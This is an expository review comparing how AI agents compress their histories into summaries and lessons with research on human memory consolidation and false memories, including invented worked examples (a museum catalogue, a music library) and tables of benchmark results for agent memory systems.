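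The researchers also tested DeMem on MemoryArena, a set of tasks such as shopping and planning group trips over several sessions. DeMem completed 24% of these on average, compared with 20% for systems that retrieve relevant text and 16% for a model given the long history. None of the tests measured the harm an agent might do by forgetting an instruction.

### Three summaries of one history

Decision loss requires someone to assign a value to each outcome, and different values lead to different summaries. Suppose a summary of the museum run has room for only two of the following lines. The figures are invented. Expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the hours the curator would need to fix it.

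| Possible line | Share of the history it covers | Work the agent repeats without it | Expected harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each search returned | 70% | 5 minutes | None |
| Which spreadsheets the agent has imported | 15% | 40 minutes | 10% × 5 hours = 0.5 hours |
| Titles can't identify duplicates | 10% | 15 minutes | 10% × 10 hours = 1 hour |
| Only the oldest spreadsheet puts the day first | 3% | None | 30% × 20 hours = 6 hours |
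| Ask before deleting | 2% | None | 50% × 40 hours = 20 hours |

If the loss is the share of the history missing from the summary (average fidelity), the best summary includes the searches and the imported spreadsheets. It covers 85% of the history but leaves an expected 27 hours of repairs.

If the aim is to continue the task, the best summary covers the imported spreadsheets and the lesson about titles. The agent then repeats only five minutes of work, but the expected repair time is still 26 hours.

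If we measure loss as expected harm, the best summary contains the rule about dates and the instruction to ask before deleting. It covers only 5% of the history, and the agent has to repeat an hour of work, but it cuts the expected repair time to an hour and a half.

A developer who tested only whether the agent finished the merge would probably choose the second summary. The agent would work quickly, and the test wouldn't detect the damage to the catalogue.

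Even expected harm can be the wrong loss function when a serious mistake is unlikely. If the chance of a wrongful deletion were 1% instead of 50%, dropping the instruction would add only 0.4 hours of expected repairs. Three of the other lines would then be worth more, so the summary would leave the instruction out. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* similarly points out that a rare history can have the maximum loss while the average loss stays close to zero. To protect such an instruction, the loss function has to limit the worst case as well as the average. For example, a rule could require the summary to keep any line whose absence might lead to more than 30 hours of repairs. That rule would keep the instruction here, however small the chance of a wrongful deletion.

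### Who sets the loss, and for which questions

People's needs presumably shape what their memories preserve. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the loss function for human memory could give extra weight to errors about danger, reward, and emotionally important parts of an experience.

Whoever writes an agent's summarizing prompt makes much of the choice about what a summary may lose, because the prompt works as an informal loss function. Anthropic's two default prompts imply different views of which losses matter, since only one mentions the user's constraints. When developers train a summarizer by reinforcement learning, the reward plays the same role. Colaco and Lahjouji warn that such training, while improving average results, may neglect rare requests for which a missing detail is crucial.

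The people who make these choices often don't have to deal with the consequences. In the museum example, the curator would have to repair the catalogue, but she probably didn't write the summarizing prompt or even see it.

Even with the right loss function, a summary has to be written before anyone knows what the agent will face next. Suppose a history contains 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the agent will need exactly one of them. One bit is enough if the needed fact is known in advance, but otherwise the summary must keep all 20 bits to guarantee a right answer. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the number of extra bits as roughly the entropy of the question, meaning the information needed to say which question will come up. Here that is only 4.3 bits, so a summary of 5.3 bits should be enough. But the curve for yes-or-no answers shows that a summary that short would give a wrong answer about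 one time in five, so their estimate is much too low, at least in this case.

The forgetting boundary in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* avoids this difficulty because the system chooses a memory state after seeing the request. Ordinary compaction happens before the next request arrives, so two histories can merge safely only if they share a good action for every request that might still come. A summarizer can therefore safely drop fewer details when the task is more open-ended. For example, histories A and C can merge if the only decision left is whether to delete the duplicates, but not if the curator might later ask whether anyone has read the catalogue cards.

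An agent can avoid this problem by keeping the full history and looking things up once a question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji compared this approach with repeated summarizing in a small experiment, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document containing 12 facts. With an archive, the model recalled about 95% of the facts, regardless of the number of compactions. With repeated summaries, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when compaction was most frequent. A larger model would probably write better summaries, so the gap might be smaller for current agents.

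The test also suited the archive because every question indicated what to look up. That may be why Salle and colleagues found no such benefit when agents had to decide whether to consult a saved history. An archive works well for facts that somebody will ask about, but not for the curator's instruction, which nothing would prompt the agent to look up.

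## How memories of events turn into general knowledge

People also keep a kind of archive, since they remember some events in detail alongside their general knowledge. *Why do we have two memory systems?* places these two kinds of memory at opposite ends of the rate-distortion curve. Episodic memories use more capacity and stay closer to what happened, while semantic memories use less and leave out the particulars. Memories of events also gradually contribute to general knowledge. If a compaction summary contributed to an agent's general knowledge in the same way, its losses would be easier to defend.

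### Gist and schema

Gist usually lasts longer than detail. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* describes an experiment by Sekeres and colleagues in which people watched film clips and recalled them ten minutes, three days or seven days later. They forgot perceptual details faster than the story. But when people recalled the same clips several times during the week, they kept the details too. *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting*, however, cites picture studies in which gist and detail faded at similar rates, or gist faded faster.

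Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, distinguish gist from schema. A gist summarizes one event, while a schema captures what similar events have in common. Someone who sees a single heist film can remember its gist, but needs to see several to learn that one of the thieves usually betrays the others.

Texts can likewise be abbreviations, which shorten an account of one thing, or abstractions, which state something that holds across many cases, including cases nobody has met yet.

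Schemas can survive the loss of details. According to *Remote spatial memory in aging*, old age and amnesia impair people's detailed memories of places but largely spare their memory of the general layout of an environment they have experienced many times.

### Why the brain needs replay

In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, H.M., who had lost large parts of both hippocampi and nearby tissue in an operation. He could not form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. Rats showed a similar pattern. Those that lost the hippocampus within a day of receiving shocks in a cage showed no sign of remembering the cage, while those that lost it later remembered much better. Researchers attribute this pattern to systems consolidation, a process in which memories gradually come to depend less on the hippocampus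 and more on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) asked why the brain doesn't store memories in the neocortex straight away. They based their answer on a neural network that learned facts about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly". They presented the facts many times in mixed order, and each presentation changed the network's weights only slightly. Changes common to many facts added up, while others cancelled out. The network came to represent robins and canaries similarly, so when it learned that a sparrow is a bird, it could also infer what sparrows can do.

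Because of this sharing, fast learning can damage what the network already knows. When the researchers taught it only about penguins, it quickly learned that they swim and cannot fly, but it began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, the same way. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, a method they called interleaved learning, the network learned more slowly, with very little harm to its existing knowledge.

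Networks can do even worse with arbitrary pairs of words. In a simulation by McCloskey and Cohen, a network lost almost all of one list of pairs before it got a single answer right on the next. People who learned two such lists could still recall more than half of the first.

According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain avoids this problem because the hippocampus stores an event quickly and later replays it, which lets the neocortex learn from it a little at a time, in between other experiences.

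People can learn better without interleaving. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports an advantage for learning one schema at a time. Whether interleaving is needed also depends on how a system learns. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that could learn only by changing its weights forgot one category while training on another. A language model that learns a fact from its context changes no weights, so it isn't at risk of this kind of forgetting.

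### Whether the detailed version survives

Early consolidation theory assumed that a memory stayed the same as it moved to the neocortex. Bartlett's experiments had already cast doubt on this, as *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation* points out. Gordon Winocur and Morris Moscovitch proposed instead that the memory changes. In their trace transformation account, the neocortex develops a version that is mostly gist, while any detailed version still depends on the hippocampus, and a person can have both.

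Some evidence supports this. In *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, when people recalled a memory in detail, their hippocampal activity was specific to that memory, whether or not it fitted what they already knew. The study had too few vague memories to show that this happened only with detailed ones. *To update or to create?* suggests that fine details may persist but be impossible to recall without a good enough cue, which fits the finding that people can often recognize a picture they studied.

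In *Overtraining Strengthens the Visual Discrimination Memory Trace Outside the Hippocampus*, rats still had amnesia when their hippocampus was damaged ten weeks after learning, which neither theory fully predicts.

If both versions can exist together, forming a general version does not require losing the original.

### When consolidation should stop

The neocortex could also learn too much from replay. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, point out that earlier models used examples in which input reliably predicted output. Real events include coincidences, and a neocortex that learned those too would overfit, like the cubic curve that passed through all four of the courier's trips.

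Their model consists of three networks. The "teacher" represents the environment and generates experiences according to

*y* = *w̄* · *x* + *ε*

where *x* is a set of 100 input features, *w̄* is the teacher's fixed weights and *ε* is random noise. The "notebook" represents the hippocampus and stores each experience after one exposure. The "student" represents the neocortex. It starts with weights of zero and adjusts them to predict *y* from *x* as the notebook replays the stored experiences. The predictability of the environment is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = *σ*²_w / *σ*²_ε, where the two variances measure how much the teacher's weights and the noise vary.

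Without noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new experiences. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, its predictions improved at first and then got worse as replay continued. With a ratio of 0.05, replay made them worse on balance. The notebook recalled old experiences accurately throughout but was poor at predicting new ones.

A simplified version with one weight shows why. Suppose the input is always 1, so a single memory has the output *w̄* + *ε*, and the student moves its weight a fraction *s* of the way from zero to that output. The expected squared error in the weight is

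(1 − *s*)² *σ*²_w + *s*² *σ*²_ε

The first term is signal that the student hasn't learned yet, and the second is noise that it has learned by mistake. The total is lowest when

*s* = SNR / (1 + SNR)

If the two variances add up to 1, the errors are as follows:

| SNR | Best fraction to learn | Error after learning nothing | Error at the best fraction | Error after learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
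| No noise | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the last row, learning the whole memory is about twenty times worse than learning nothing.

Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory at roughly the point where further consolidation would make predictions worse. In their simulations, the system could find this point by keeping some memories out of training and stopping when its predictions for those memories began to get worse. They doubt that the brain uses exactly this method.

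On this theory, whether something should be consolidated into the neocortex depends on how predictable it is, not how detailed. In the paper's example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds catch fish and strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the color of the strawberries, which can stay in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. An arbitrary fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can still be worth consolidating if it is reliable.

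The theory could explain why hippocampal damage affects old memories in some studies and spares them in others. But nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable a real experience is, so Sun and colleagues call the theory's fit with past experiments inconclusive.

Even if the theory is right, it supports keeping coincidences out of general knowledge, but not deleting the memories themselves. Deleting them would not improve the student's predictions, and it would remove the material that the student learns from.

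### Networks that distort what they recall

The student in that model learns a single relationship. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, trained a network to reconstruct whole scenes. First, a network representing the hippocampus stored 10,000 images after one exposure each. When the researchers fed it random noise, it produced stored images, which served as replay. They used these to train a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and then rebuilds the image from them. Training minimized

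reconstruction error + divergence of the latent variables from a standard distribution

The second term makes it possible to choose new values for the latent variables and still get a plausible image.

After training on handwritten digits, the network made each one look more typical of its kind. In pictures with unusual framing, it also shrank objects that appeared larger than normal and enlarged those that appeared smaller. People seem to make similar errors, though researchers disagree about how consistently. A version trained on simple stories was more prone to the DRM word-list illusion when the lists were longer, as people are.

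The same latent variables let the network generate new scenes. It could, for instance, apply the difference between a picture of a cylinder and one of a sphere to a third picture. This is a working example of Schacter's claim that one process can produce both a benefit and an error, though it cannot show that the brain works this way.

The distortions also varied in size. In an extended version of the model, the hippocampal network also kept details that the autoencoder predicted badly. Keeping more of these details made recall more accurate but took more storage, which is the trade-off the budget claim describes.

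In *GENESIS*, D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) criticize most such models for letting events shape general knowledge but not the reverse. In their system, an image passes through a network representing the neocortex before the system stores it, so general knowledge influences the memory from the start. When this network had very little capacity, different examples of the same digit collapsed into one prototype. With more capacity, it could generate combinations missing from its training, such as a red five, without reducing every five to one prototype. It received separate labels for digits and colors, though, so it did not have to learn that the two can vary independently.

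A more recent model is closer to an AI agent. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), a language model, Mistral 7B, stands in for the neocortex. The system stores the gist of a short story as one vector, which takes up the space of a single token, and can also store the phrases that are hardest to predict from the gist. To recall the story, the language model rebuilds it from what is stored. In one story, a woman called Jane overslept on her first day at a new job. When the model rebuilt this story from the gist alone, it added that she had got lost looking for the office.

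Spens and Burgess then trained the language model on its own reconstructions, which introduced further errors. They call the result an "approximation of an approximation". To see where the errors came from, they trained copies of the model on different kinds of Wikipedia article and then on "The War of the Ghosts". The copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged the wounded man, and the one trained on sport articles had the men play football.

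The same study includes a clear case of abstraction. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2, on chains of relatives from 100,000 invented families, all with the same structure but different names. The model could then work out relationships in families it had not been trained on. It had learned the structure the families shared, which it could not have learned from a summary of one family.

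### What a summary of one run can generalize

Compaction is more like the way this system stores a story than the way it learns about families. Spens and Burgess distinguish memory "in context" from memory "in weights", and a compaction summary exists only in context. The weights stay frozen, so a run cannot change what the model knows about other subjects, whether the run was useful or misleading. Some systems save lessons from many runs, but in a separate step from compaction.

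A summary usually covers one run, and much of it is true only of that run. "I have imported two" is shorter than the museum agent's record of importing the spreadsheets, but no more general. But a single run can contain many similar cases that the agent can generalize from. The agent's lesson about titles is an abstraction because it came from 140 prints and applies to records the agent has not seen yet.

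The date rule shows how abstraction can go wrong, because it was true of only one spreadsheet. Comparing it with the rest of the history would have exposed the error, but ordinary compaction has no step for this. In the model of Sun and colleagues, the student can make a similar check by testing its predictions on memories kept out of training.

Compaction has no interleaving either. Each summary usually builds on the last one, so recent events may have too much influence on how the summarizer describes the task. Compaction would be closer to replay if the summarizer reread parts of the original history, assuming the software has kept it.

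People build most of their schemas from their own experience, whereas a summarizer gets its schemas from pretraining and from its prompt. The Wikipedia experiment shows how much a model's earlier training can affect what it adds to a story. Headings in the prompt may have a similar effect. Spens and Burgess cite an experiment in which people saw ambiguous sketches after learning what category to expect, and later drew them from memory as more typical of that category. Similarly, a heading such as "important discoveries" might lead a summarizer to report suspected duplicates as confirmed ones.

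A summary of one run is therefore mostly abbreviation, with some abstraction where the run contained enough similar cases. This weakens the comparison with human memory, where losing the details of one event matters less if the person has learned the same thing from many others. The girl can still know about birds after forgetting her father's shirt. If the museum agent loses the record that two of its suspected duplicates were different vases, it can't recover that fact from anything else it knows.

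## Whether false memories help people solve problems

False memories can also be useful. The most direct evidence comes from word puzzles. People who wrongly remember hearing a word are more likely to solve a later puzzle whose answer is that word.

People may solve puzzles better because they believe they heard the word, or simply because the word is on their minds. Or a single process, such as quickly connecting related ideas, may both help with puzzles and cause false memories. Only a benefit from the belief itself would support the useful-error claim. If having the word in mind is enough, people would do just as well if they correctly remembered that they had thought of it themselves.

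### Word puzzles and false recall

In a remote-associates problem, people see three words and look for a fourth that forms a common word or phrase with each. One problem in *A Brighter Side to Memory Illusions* (Howe, Garner and colleagues, 2010) consists of "tooth", "sixteen" and "heart". The answer is "sweet", as in "sweet tooth", "sweet sixteen" and "sweetheart". Such problems are hard because the first associations that come to mind are often wrong. "Tooth" may suggest "brush", but "brush" doesn't go with "sixteen".

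"Sweet" is also the missing word in a DRM list, so someone who has just heard "sour", "candy", "sugar" and "bitter" may already be thinking of it. The researchers left "tooth" off the list because it appears in the puzzle. They attribute the effect to spreading activation, the idea that thinking of one word makes related words easier to bring to mind.

In *Can False Memories Prime Problem Solutions?* (Howe, Garner and colleagues, 2010), 42 students listened to four DRM lists. After each list they counted backwards by threes for 30 seconds and then recalled as many words as they could. They wrongly recalled the missing word 56% of the time. They then had up to a minute for each of eight puzzles, four of which had the missing words as their answers.

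The study with the "sweet" puzzle repeated this with 30 children aged about 11 and 30 adults, using easier problems. A third study, *Priming analogical reasoning with false memories* (Howe, Garner and colleagues, 2015), gave 25 students analogies such as "peace is to dove as courage is to what?", where the answer is "lion". The researchers chose analogies whose words rarely suggest the answer by association, so that the students had to work out the relationship.

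The results give the share of problems people solved and the average time they took:

| Experiment | Falsely recalled the answer | Heard the list but did not recall the answer | Did not hear the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, word puzzles | 65%, 31 seconds | 45%, 45 seconds | 48%, 44 seconds |
| Children and adults, easier word puzzles | 86%, 18 seconds | 67%, 25 seconds | 64%, 28 seconds |
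| Students, analogies | 94%, 4 seconds | 60%, 9 seconds | 62%, 11 seconds |

In all three experiments, hearing the list seemed to help only people who falsely recalled the answer. However, the 94% figure is less reliable than it looks. Students in that experiment recalled only 26% of the missing words, so the figure is based on about 26 problems in total.

The third study also introduced a trickier kind of analogy, such as "fur is to bear as bark is to what?", with four answers to choose from. The correct answer is "tree", but "fur" and "bear" make people think of animals, and the most common wrong answer to such analogies was the word that fitted the misleading theme, here "dog". Howe and colleagues report that false memories helped with these analogies too. But someone with "tree" already in mind might simply find that option more attractive, without reasoning any better.

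A more general problem is that the researchers could not randomly assign people to have false memories. Instead, they sorted the puzzles afterwards by what each person had recalled. If "sweet" comes easily to someone for unrelated reasons, that person may be more likely both to recall it falsely and to solve the puzzle.

A fairer comparison is between puzzles whose lists people had heard and puzzles whose lists they hadn't, regardless of what they recalled. The advantage is then smaller, with the 42 students solving 55% of the first group and 48% of the second. Howe and colleagues also ran a version without a recall test, in which 11 students solved 53% of the puzzles whose lists they had heard and 39% of the others. In a similar version with 11 children and 11 adults, the figures were 79% and 56%. Hearing the list appears to help, but these comparisons can't show whether a false belief is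 responsible.

### Thinking of the word without believing it

To separate the effect of seeing a puzzle's answer from the effect of falsely remembering it, Howe, Wilkinson and colleagues (2015) compared three groups in *On the adaptive function of children's and adults' false memories*. The participants were 36 children and 36 adults. The first group heard DRM lists related to half of the puzzles and then took a recognition test. The second heard the same lists but took no test. The third heard unrelated lists but saw the puzzle answers among the words on its recognition test, which gave them no reason to remember the answers falsely.

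The first two groups solved 30 and 35 percentage points more of the primed puzzles than of the others. For the group that only saw the answers on the test, the difference was 12 points. In an earlier experiment with 48 students, who saw the lists on a screen, the difference was 21 and 14 points for the groups that studied the related lists and zero for the group that only saw the answers on the test.

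Thinking of a word therefore seems to help more than reading it. But a list gives people ten related words to think about, rather than a single glimpse of the answer, so the amount of exposure could explain the difference. The 12-point gain is some evidence that a word can help without a false memory of having studied it.

Howe and colleagues lean towards this explanation. In the study with the "sweet" puzzle, they describe the recall test as "a proxy measure for activation strength". On this view, people who falsely recall "sweet" do better because the word is strongly active in their minds, and the recall test only measures this. A good test would ask people to write down words that came to mind but that they decided were not on the list. If those words helped as much as falsely recalled ones, people wouldn't need to believe a word was on the list to benefit from it.

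### Taking the belief away

Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2016) tried to change people's belief in their memories directly in *Undermining Belief in False Memories Leads to Less Efficient Problem-solving Behavior*. They gave 34 students 16 word lists, half of which contained the word that would later solve a puzzle. After a recognition test, a computer told the students that some of these words had not been on the lists and congratulated them on others. The experimenter supported this feedback with a fake printed list.

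The students then rated how clearly they remembered each word and, separately, how strongly they believed it had been there. For 56% of the missing words that the computer challenged, they still remembered the word but believed much less strongly that it had been there.

Students solved 36% of the puzzles when they had lost belief in a false memory and 49% when they still believed it. The pattern reversed for words that had really been on the lists, where students solved 52% after losing belief in the memory and 40% when they still believed it. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 71 people and also varied which words they challenged. This time, losing the belief made people solve fewer puzzles for both kinds of word, and the effect was still there a week later.

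This is the best evidence that believing a false memory helps, but the correction may have also made people reluctant to use the word. Someone just told "Sorry, your previous answer was incorrect" about the word "bread" may hesitate to offer "bread" as the answer to a puzzle. The researchers told participants that the puzzles belonged to a separate experiment, which may have reduced this problem. A comparison group that received no feedback would show whether the correction hurt performance, the congratulations improved it, or both.

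Even if belief helps, the larger experiment doesn't suggest that the memory has to be false, because losing belief in a true memory had much the same effect as losing belief in a false one. Howe and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment in which false memories sped up simple analogies and true ones did not. They attribute such differences to the fact that people remember words they think of themselves better than words they are given. On that explanation, the benefit comes from generating the word rather than from being mistaken about its source.

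In all these experiments, the researchers also chose lists whose missing words were the answers, so the false memory was certain to be relevant. Outside the laboratory, a false memory could just as easily suggest a wrong answer. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that even the theme of a helpful list might get in the way. Someone thinking about sugary food may be slower to see the connection with "heart", which has more to do with love.

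Mark Howe is a co-author of all these priming experiments, so replications by independent groups would make the effect more convincing.

### False memories about danger

Garner and Howe (2014), in *False memories from survival processing make better primes for problem-solving*, report that false memories of survival-related information help people solve puzzles more than other false memories do. *Positive consequences of false memories* reports the same for children and adults, and also finds that people are more likely to form false memories of survival-related words than of other words.

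Howe and colleagues give the example of an animal that finds a predator's tracks and droppings at a watering hole and later falsely remembers seeing the predator. It may then return at a different time or by a safer route, whereas an animal that correctly remembers seeing no predator may be less careful.

This would be a useful error, but the comparison is a little unfair to the accurate animal. An animal that remembered the tracks and understood what they meant would have just as much reason to be careful. The false memory is useful only if the animal would otherwise forget the tracks or fail to draw the right conclusion from them. Even then, the benefit has to outweigh the harm from avoiding safe water.

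### Creativity and the word-list illusion

Remote-associates problems test convergent thinking, or finding the one answer that fits. People who do well on them also tend to be more susceptible to the DRM illusion. *Linking creativity and false memory* (Thakral, 2021) replicated this result. The evidence is less consistent for divergent thinking, or coming up with many different ideas, such as unusual uses for an everyday object. However, Thakral, Barberio and colleagues (2022) found that people who were better at divergent thinking had more false memories.

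These correlations suggest a shared process. Someone who quickly associates "candy" with "sweet" could be both good at the puzzles and prone to the illusion, even if the false memory itself doesn't help.

Warner and colleagues found that people who generalized better had slightly fewer false memories, so not every useful ability is associated with more false memories. But they also cite research in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were worse at drawing inferences from memory and had fewer false memories. Such damage can impair several processes at once, though, so this doesn't prove that inference and false memory depend on the same process.

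Experiments that change how people think provide better evidence than correlations. Schacter describes an exercise in which people watch a short video of everyday activities and answer detailed questions about it. Afterwards, they imagine future events in more detail than people who only give their general impressions of the video, and they do better on tests of practical problem solving and divergent thinking. In another experiment, people who did the exercise between studying DRM lists and recalling them falsely recalled more words that were missing from the lists, but didn't correctly recall more of the listed words.

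Planning can also increase false memories. Dewhurst and colleagues asked people to imagine a future holiday and rate how relevant each word on a DRM list would be to planning it. They had more false memories than people who related the words to a past event or rated the words' pleasantness, but they were no better at remembering the words actually on the list. The experiment links false memories to thinking about the future, but it doesn't show that they improved anyone's plans.

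### Correct inferences and mixed-up details

In their inference experiments, Alexis Carpenter and Schacter measured a benefit and an error in the same task. In 2017 they showed people pairs of scenes that shared an object. In one pair, a man held a toy in a living room with a white couch, and a boy held the same toy in another with a brown couch. Participants tried to remember the details and work out which people were connected.

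The next day, the researchers tested participants on the details of half the scenes, then on the connections, and then on the details of the remaining scenes. Participants were more likely to put the man in the room with the brown couch when they correctly connected him with the boy than when they got the connection wrong, but only for details tested after the connections. The pattern held in four experiments.

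The confusion therefore seems to arise when people bring both scenes to mind to make the connection, not when they first see them.

In 2018 the same researchers found a similar effect with labels that marked each person as "high value" or "low value". In a later brain-scanning study, when people wrongly remembered the brown couch after a correct inference, activity in the front of the hippocampus resembled the pattern the brown couch had produced earlier. The same region was involved in making the inferences correctly.

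These experiments support a shared process but count against the useful-error claim in this case, because the mix-up appears only after the inference, so it can't have helped people make it. They also suggest that people could avoid the mix-up by writing down which couch was in which room before making the inference and consulting the note afterwards.

A study in mice points to a possible mechanism. Brain cells that store one event remain easier to activate for about six hours, so a second event in that time may recruit some of the same cells. This can link related memories, but it can also confuse them. Mice that had learned to fear one tone also froze at a harmless tone they heard three hours later, but not at one they heard the next day. Switching off the cells that stored the first event reduced the fear of the harmless tone. The study didn't test whether linking the two events helped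 the mice.

### An equivalent test for agents

In the word puzzles, a false memory gives the right answer even though it is wrong about the past. A compaction summary can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the museum agent guesses that a group of unsigned prints came from one donor, and the summary attributes that guess to the curator. If the guess is right, it may help the agent find a missing record, even though the curator never mentioned a donor.

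To find out what makes the line useful, researchers could run the same task many times from the same point, using summaries that differ only in how they treat the donor:

- The first version says that the curator identified the donor.
- The second gives the donor as the agent's own unconfirmed guess.
- The third leaves the donor out.

If the agent does equally well with the false statement and the labelled guess, and worse when given neither, it needed only the idea. If it does better with the false statement than with the labelled guess, believing the statement helps, perhaps because the agent spends less time checking. But the same sentence would help just as much if it were true, because an agent that sees only the summary can't tell whether the curator really said it.

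The researchers would have to assign the versions at random. Comparing runs in which the summarizer happened to make an error with runs in which it didn't would have the same problem as the experiments that sorted puzzles by what people recalled. They would also need tasks in which the guess is wrong, to measure how much harm misplaced confidence does. The same design would work for agents that reuse inaccurate lessons from earlier runs.

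To test for a shared process, researchers could give the same histories to several summarizers and see whether those that draw more correct inferences also get more sources wrong. They could also ask each summarizer who said what, both before and after it draws an inference, as Carpenter and Schacter did with the couches. One result already casts some doubt on whether agents face a strict trade-off. When Zhan and colleagues told models to keep track of who had made each claim, the models made far fewer source errors and kept almost as many claims.

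## Lessons and skills distilled from agents' past runs

A compaction summary helps an agent finish its current task. Some systems also turn finished runs into short lessons, workflows or pieces of code for later tasks. These systems are the strongest argument that agents can benefit from losing information, because a good lesson omits nearly everything about the run it came from and can still help with a task nobody had anticipated.

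### Early systems

Systems from 2023 introduced most of the main ideas. A Reflexion agent writes a short reflection on the feedback it received and keeps that reflection for later attempts. In Generative Agents, simulated people periodically reflect on their recorded experiences and look up memories by how recent, important and relevant they are. Voyager plays Minecraft and saves its skills as code. *EvoSkill* (2026) notes that Voyager could use skills from one Minecraft world to solve new tasks in another.

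ExpeL draws general insights from a set of training tasks. A model can add, edit, upvote or downvote an insight, and the system deletes any insight whose score falls to zero (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, 2026). ExpeL also shows the agent relevant past runs (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026), so its insights do not replace the record of those runs.

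### How current systems write lessons

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a system of that name that follows these steps for each new task:

1. The system finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the new task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
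4. The model writes up to three lessons, about what worked if the attempt succeeded and about how to avoid the mistake if it failed. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice, which should not be specific to one website or request.
5. The system stores the lessons beside the original trajectory. It doesn't revise or delete old ones.

In one check, the judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but in simulations the agent's results changed little as the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%.

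*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that keeps one long "playbook" of separate entries. The agent attempts a task and marks which entries helped and which misled it. A second model call, the Reflector, draws lessons from the attempt, and a third, the Curator, turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook. Counters record how often each entry has helped or done harm.

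IBM's altk-evolve (Jayaram and colleagues, 2026) is also designed to avoid losing lessons. It writes one to three lessons per run, groups similar ones, and merges two only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting guideline records how many lessons it came from, and these counts must add up to the original number of lessons. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the system drew 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged them into 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from one lesson each.

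### From a trajectory to a lesson

One of altk-evolve's guidelines shows what can be lost when an agent's past runs are distilled into a lesson. Many online services return long lists one page at a time, and the guideline for reading them was to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". The run below is invented, but the guideline and the failure it caused are real.

Suppose a user asks how many songs in her library are longer than five minutes. The agent logs in to her music app and requests the songs in pages of 20. It receives 20 songs, then another 20, then 7. It concludes that the third page is the last, counts the long songs among the 47 and gives the right answer.

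| Part of the run | In the lesson? | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| The 47 songs and their lengths | No | None, because later tasks involve other lists |
| How the agent logged in | No | The agent has to work this out again |
| The agent requested pages until one came back short | Yes | |
| The agent had set the page size to 20 itself | No | The agent may use the rule when it doesn't know the page size |

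The lesson also adds a claim that was not in the run, that a short page is the last page of any list. That is true only if the agent knows how many items a full page holds.

In the real failure, the agent assumed that a full page held 20 items, but the service's default was 5, so the agent took the first page for the last and missed the rest. The agent had passed the same task without any memory. Many runs had independently produced this guideline, but Jayaram and colleagues point out that this shows only that a lesson is common, not that it is correct. They reworded the guideline by hand to say that the agent should set the page size explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty. The agent then passed the task again.

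### Lessons compared with raw trajectories

Several studies have compared agents with no memory, agents that could see past runs and agents with lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) did so for nine combinations of model and benchmark in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who found that repeated revision distorts lessons, also compared ACE's lessons with the runs they came from. WebArena tests agents on websites, AppWorld on simulated apps such as email and payments, and ALFWorld on household tasks described in text. The figures are the share of tasks completed.

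| Study | Benchmark and model | No memory | Past runs | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% |
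| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% |
| Wang, Panaganti and Zhou | Average of nine combinations | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% |

Lessons did better than past runs in the studies by people who had built a system for writing lessons, and past runs mostly did better in the other two. One reason may be how many past runs the agents saw. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the agent saw one similar run, drawn only from successful ones. In the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, it saw the whole collection.

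Learning from failure explains only part of the advantage of lessons over records of past runs. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.6% when given records of successful runs and 46.5% when given lessons from successes alone. Including failures raised the score with lessons to 49.7%, but the score with records only to 41.7%. A lesson can identify where a failed run went wrong, which the record alone doesn't show the agent.

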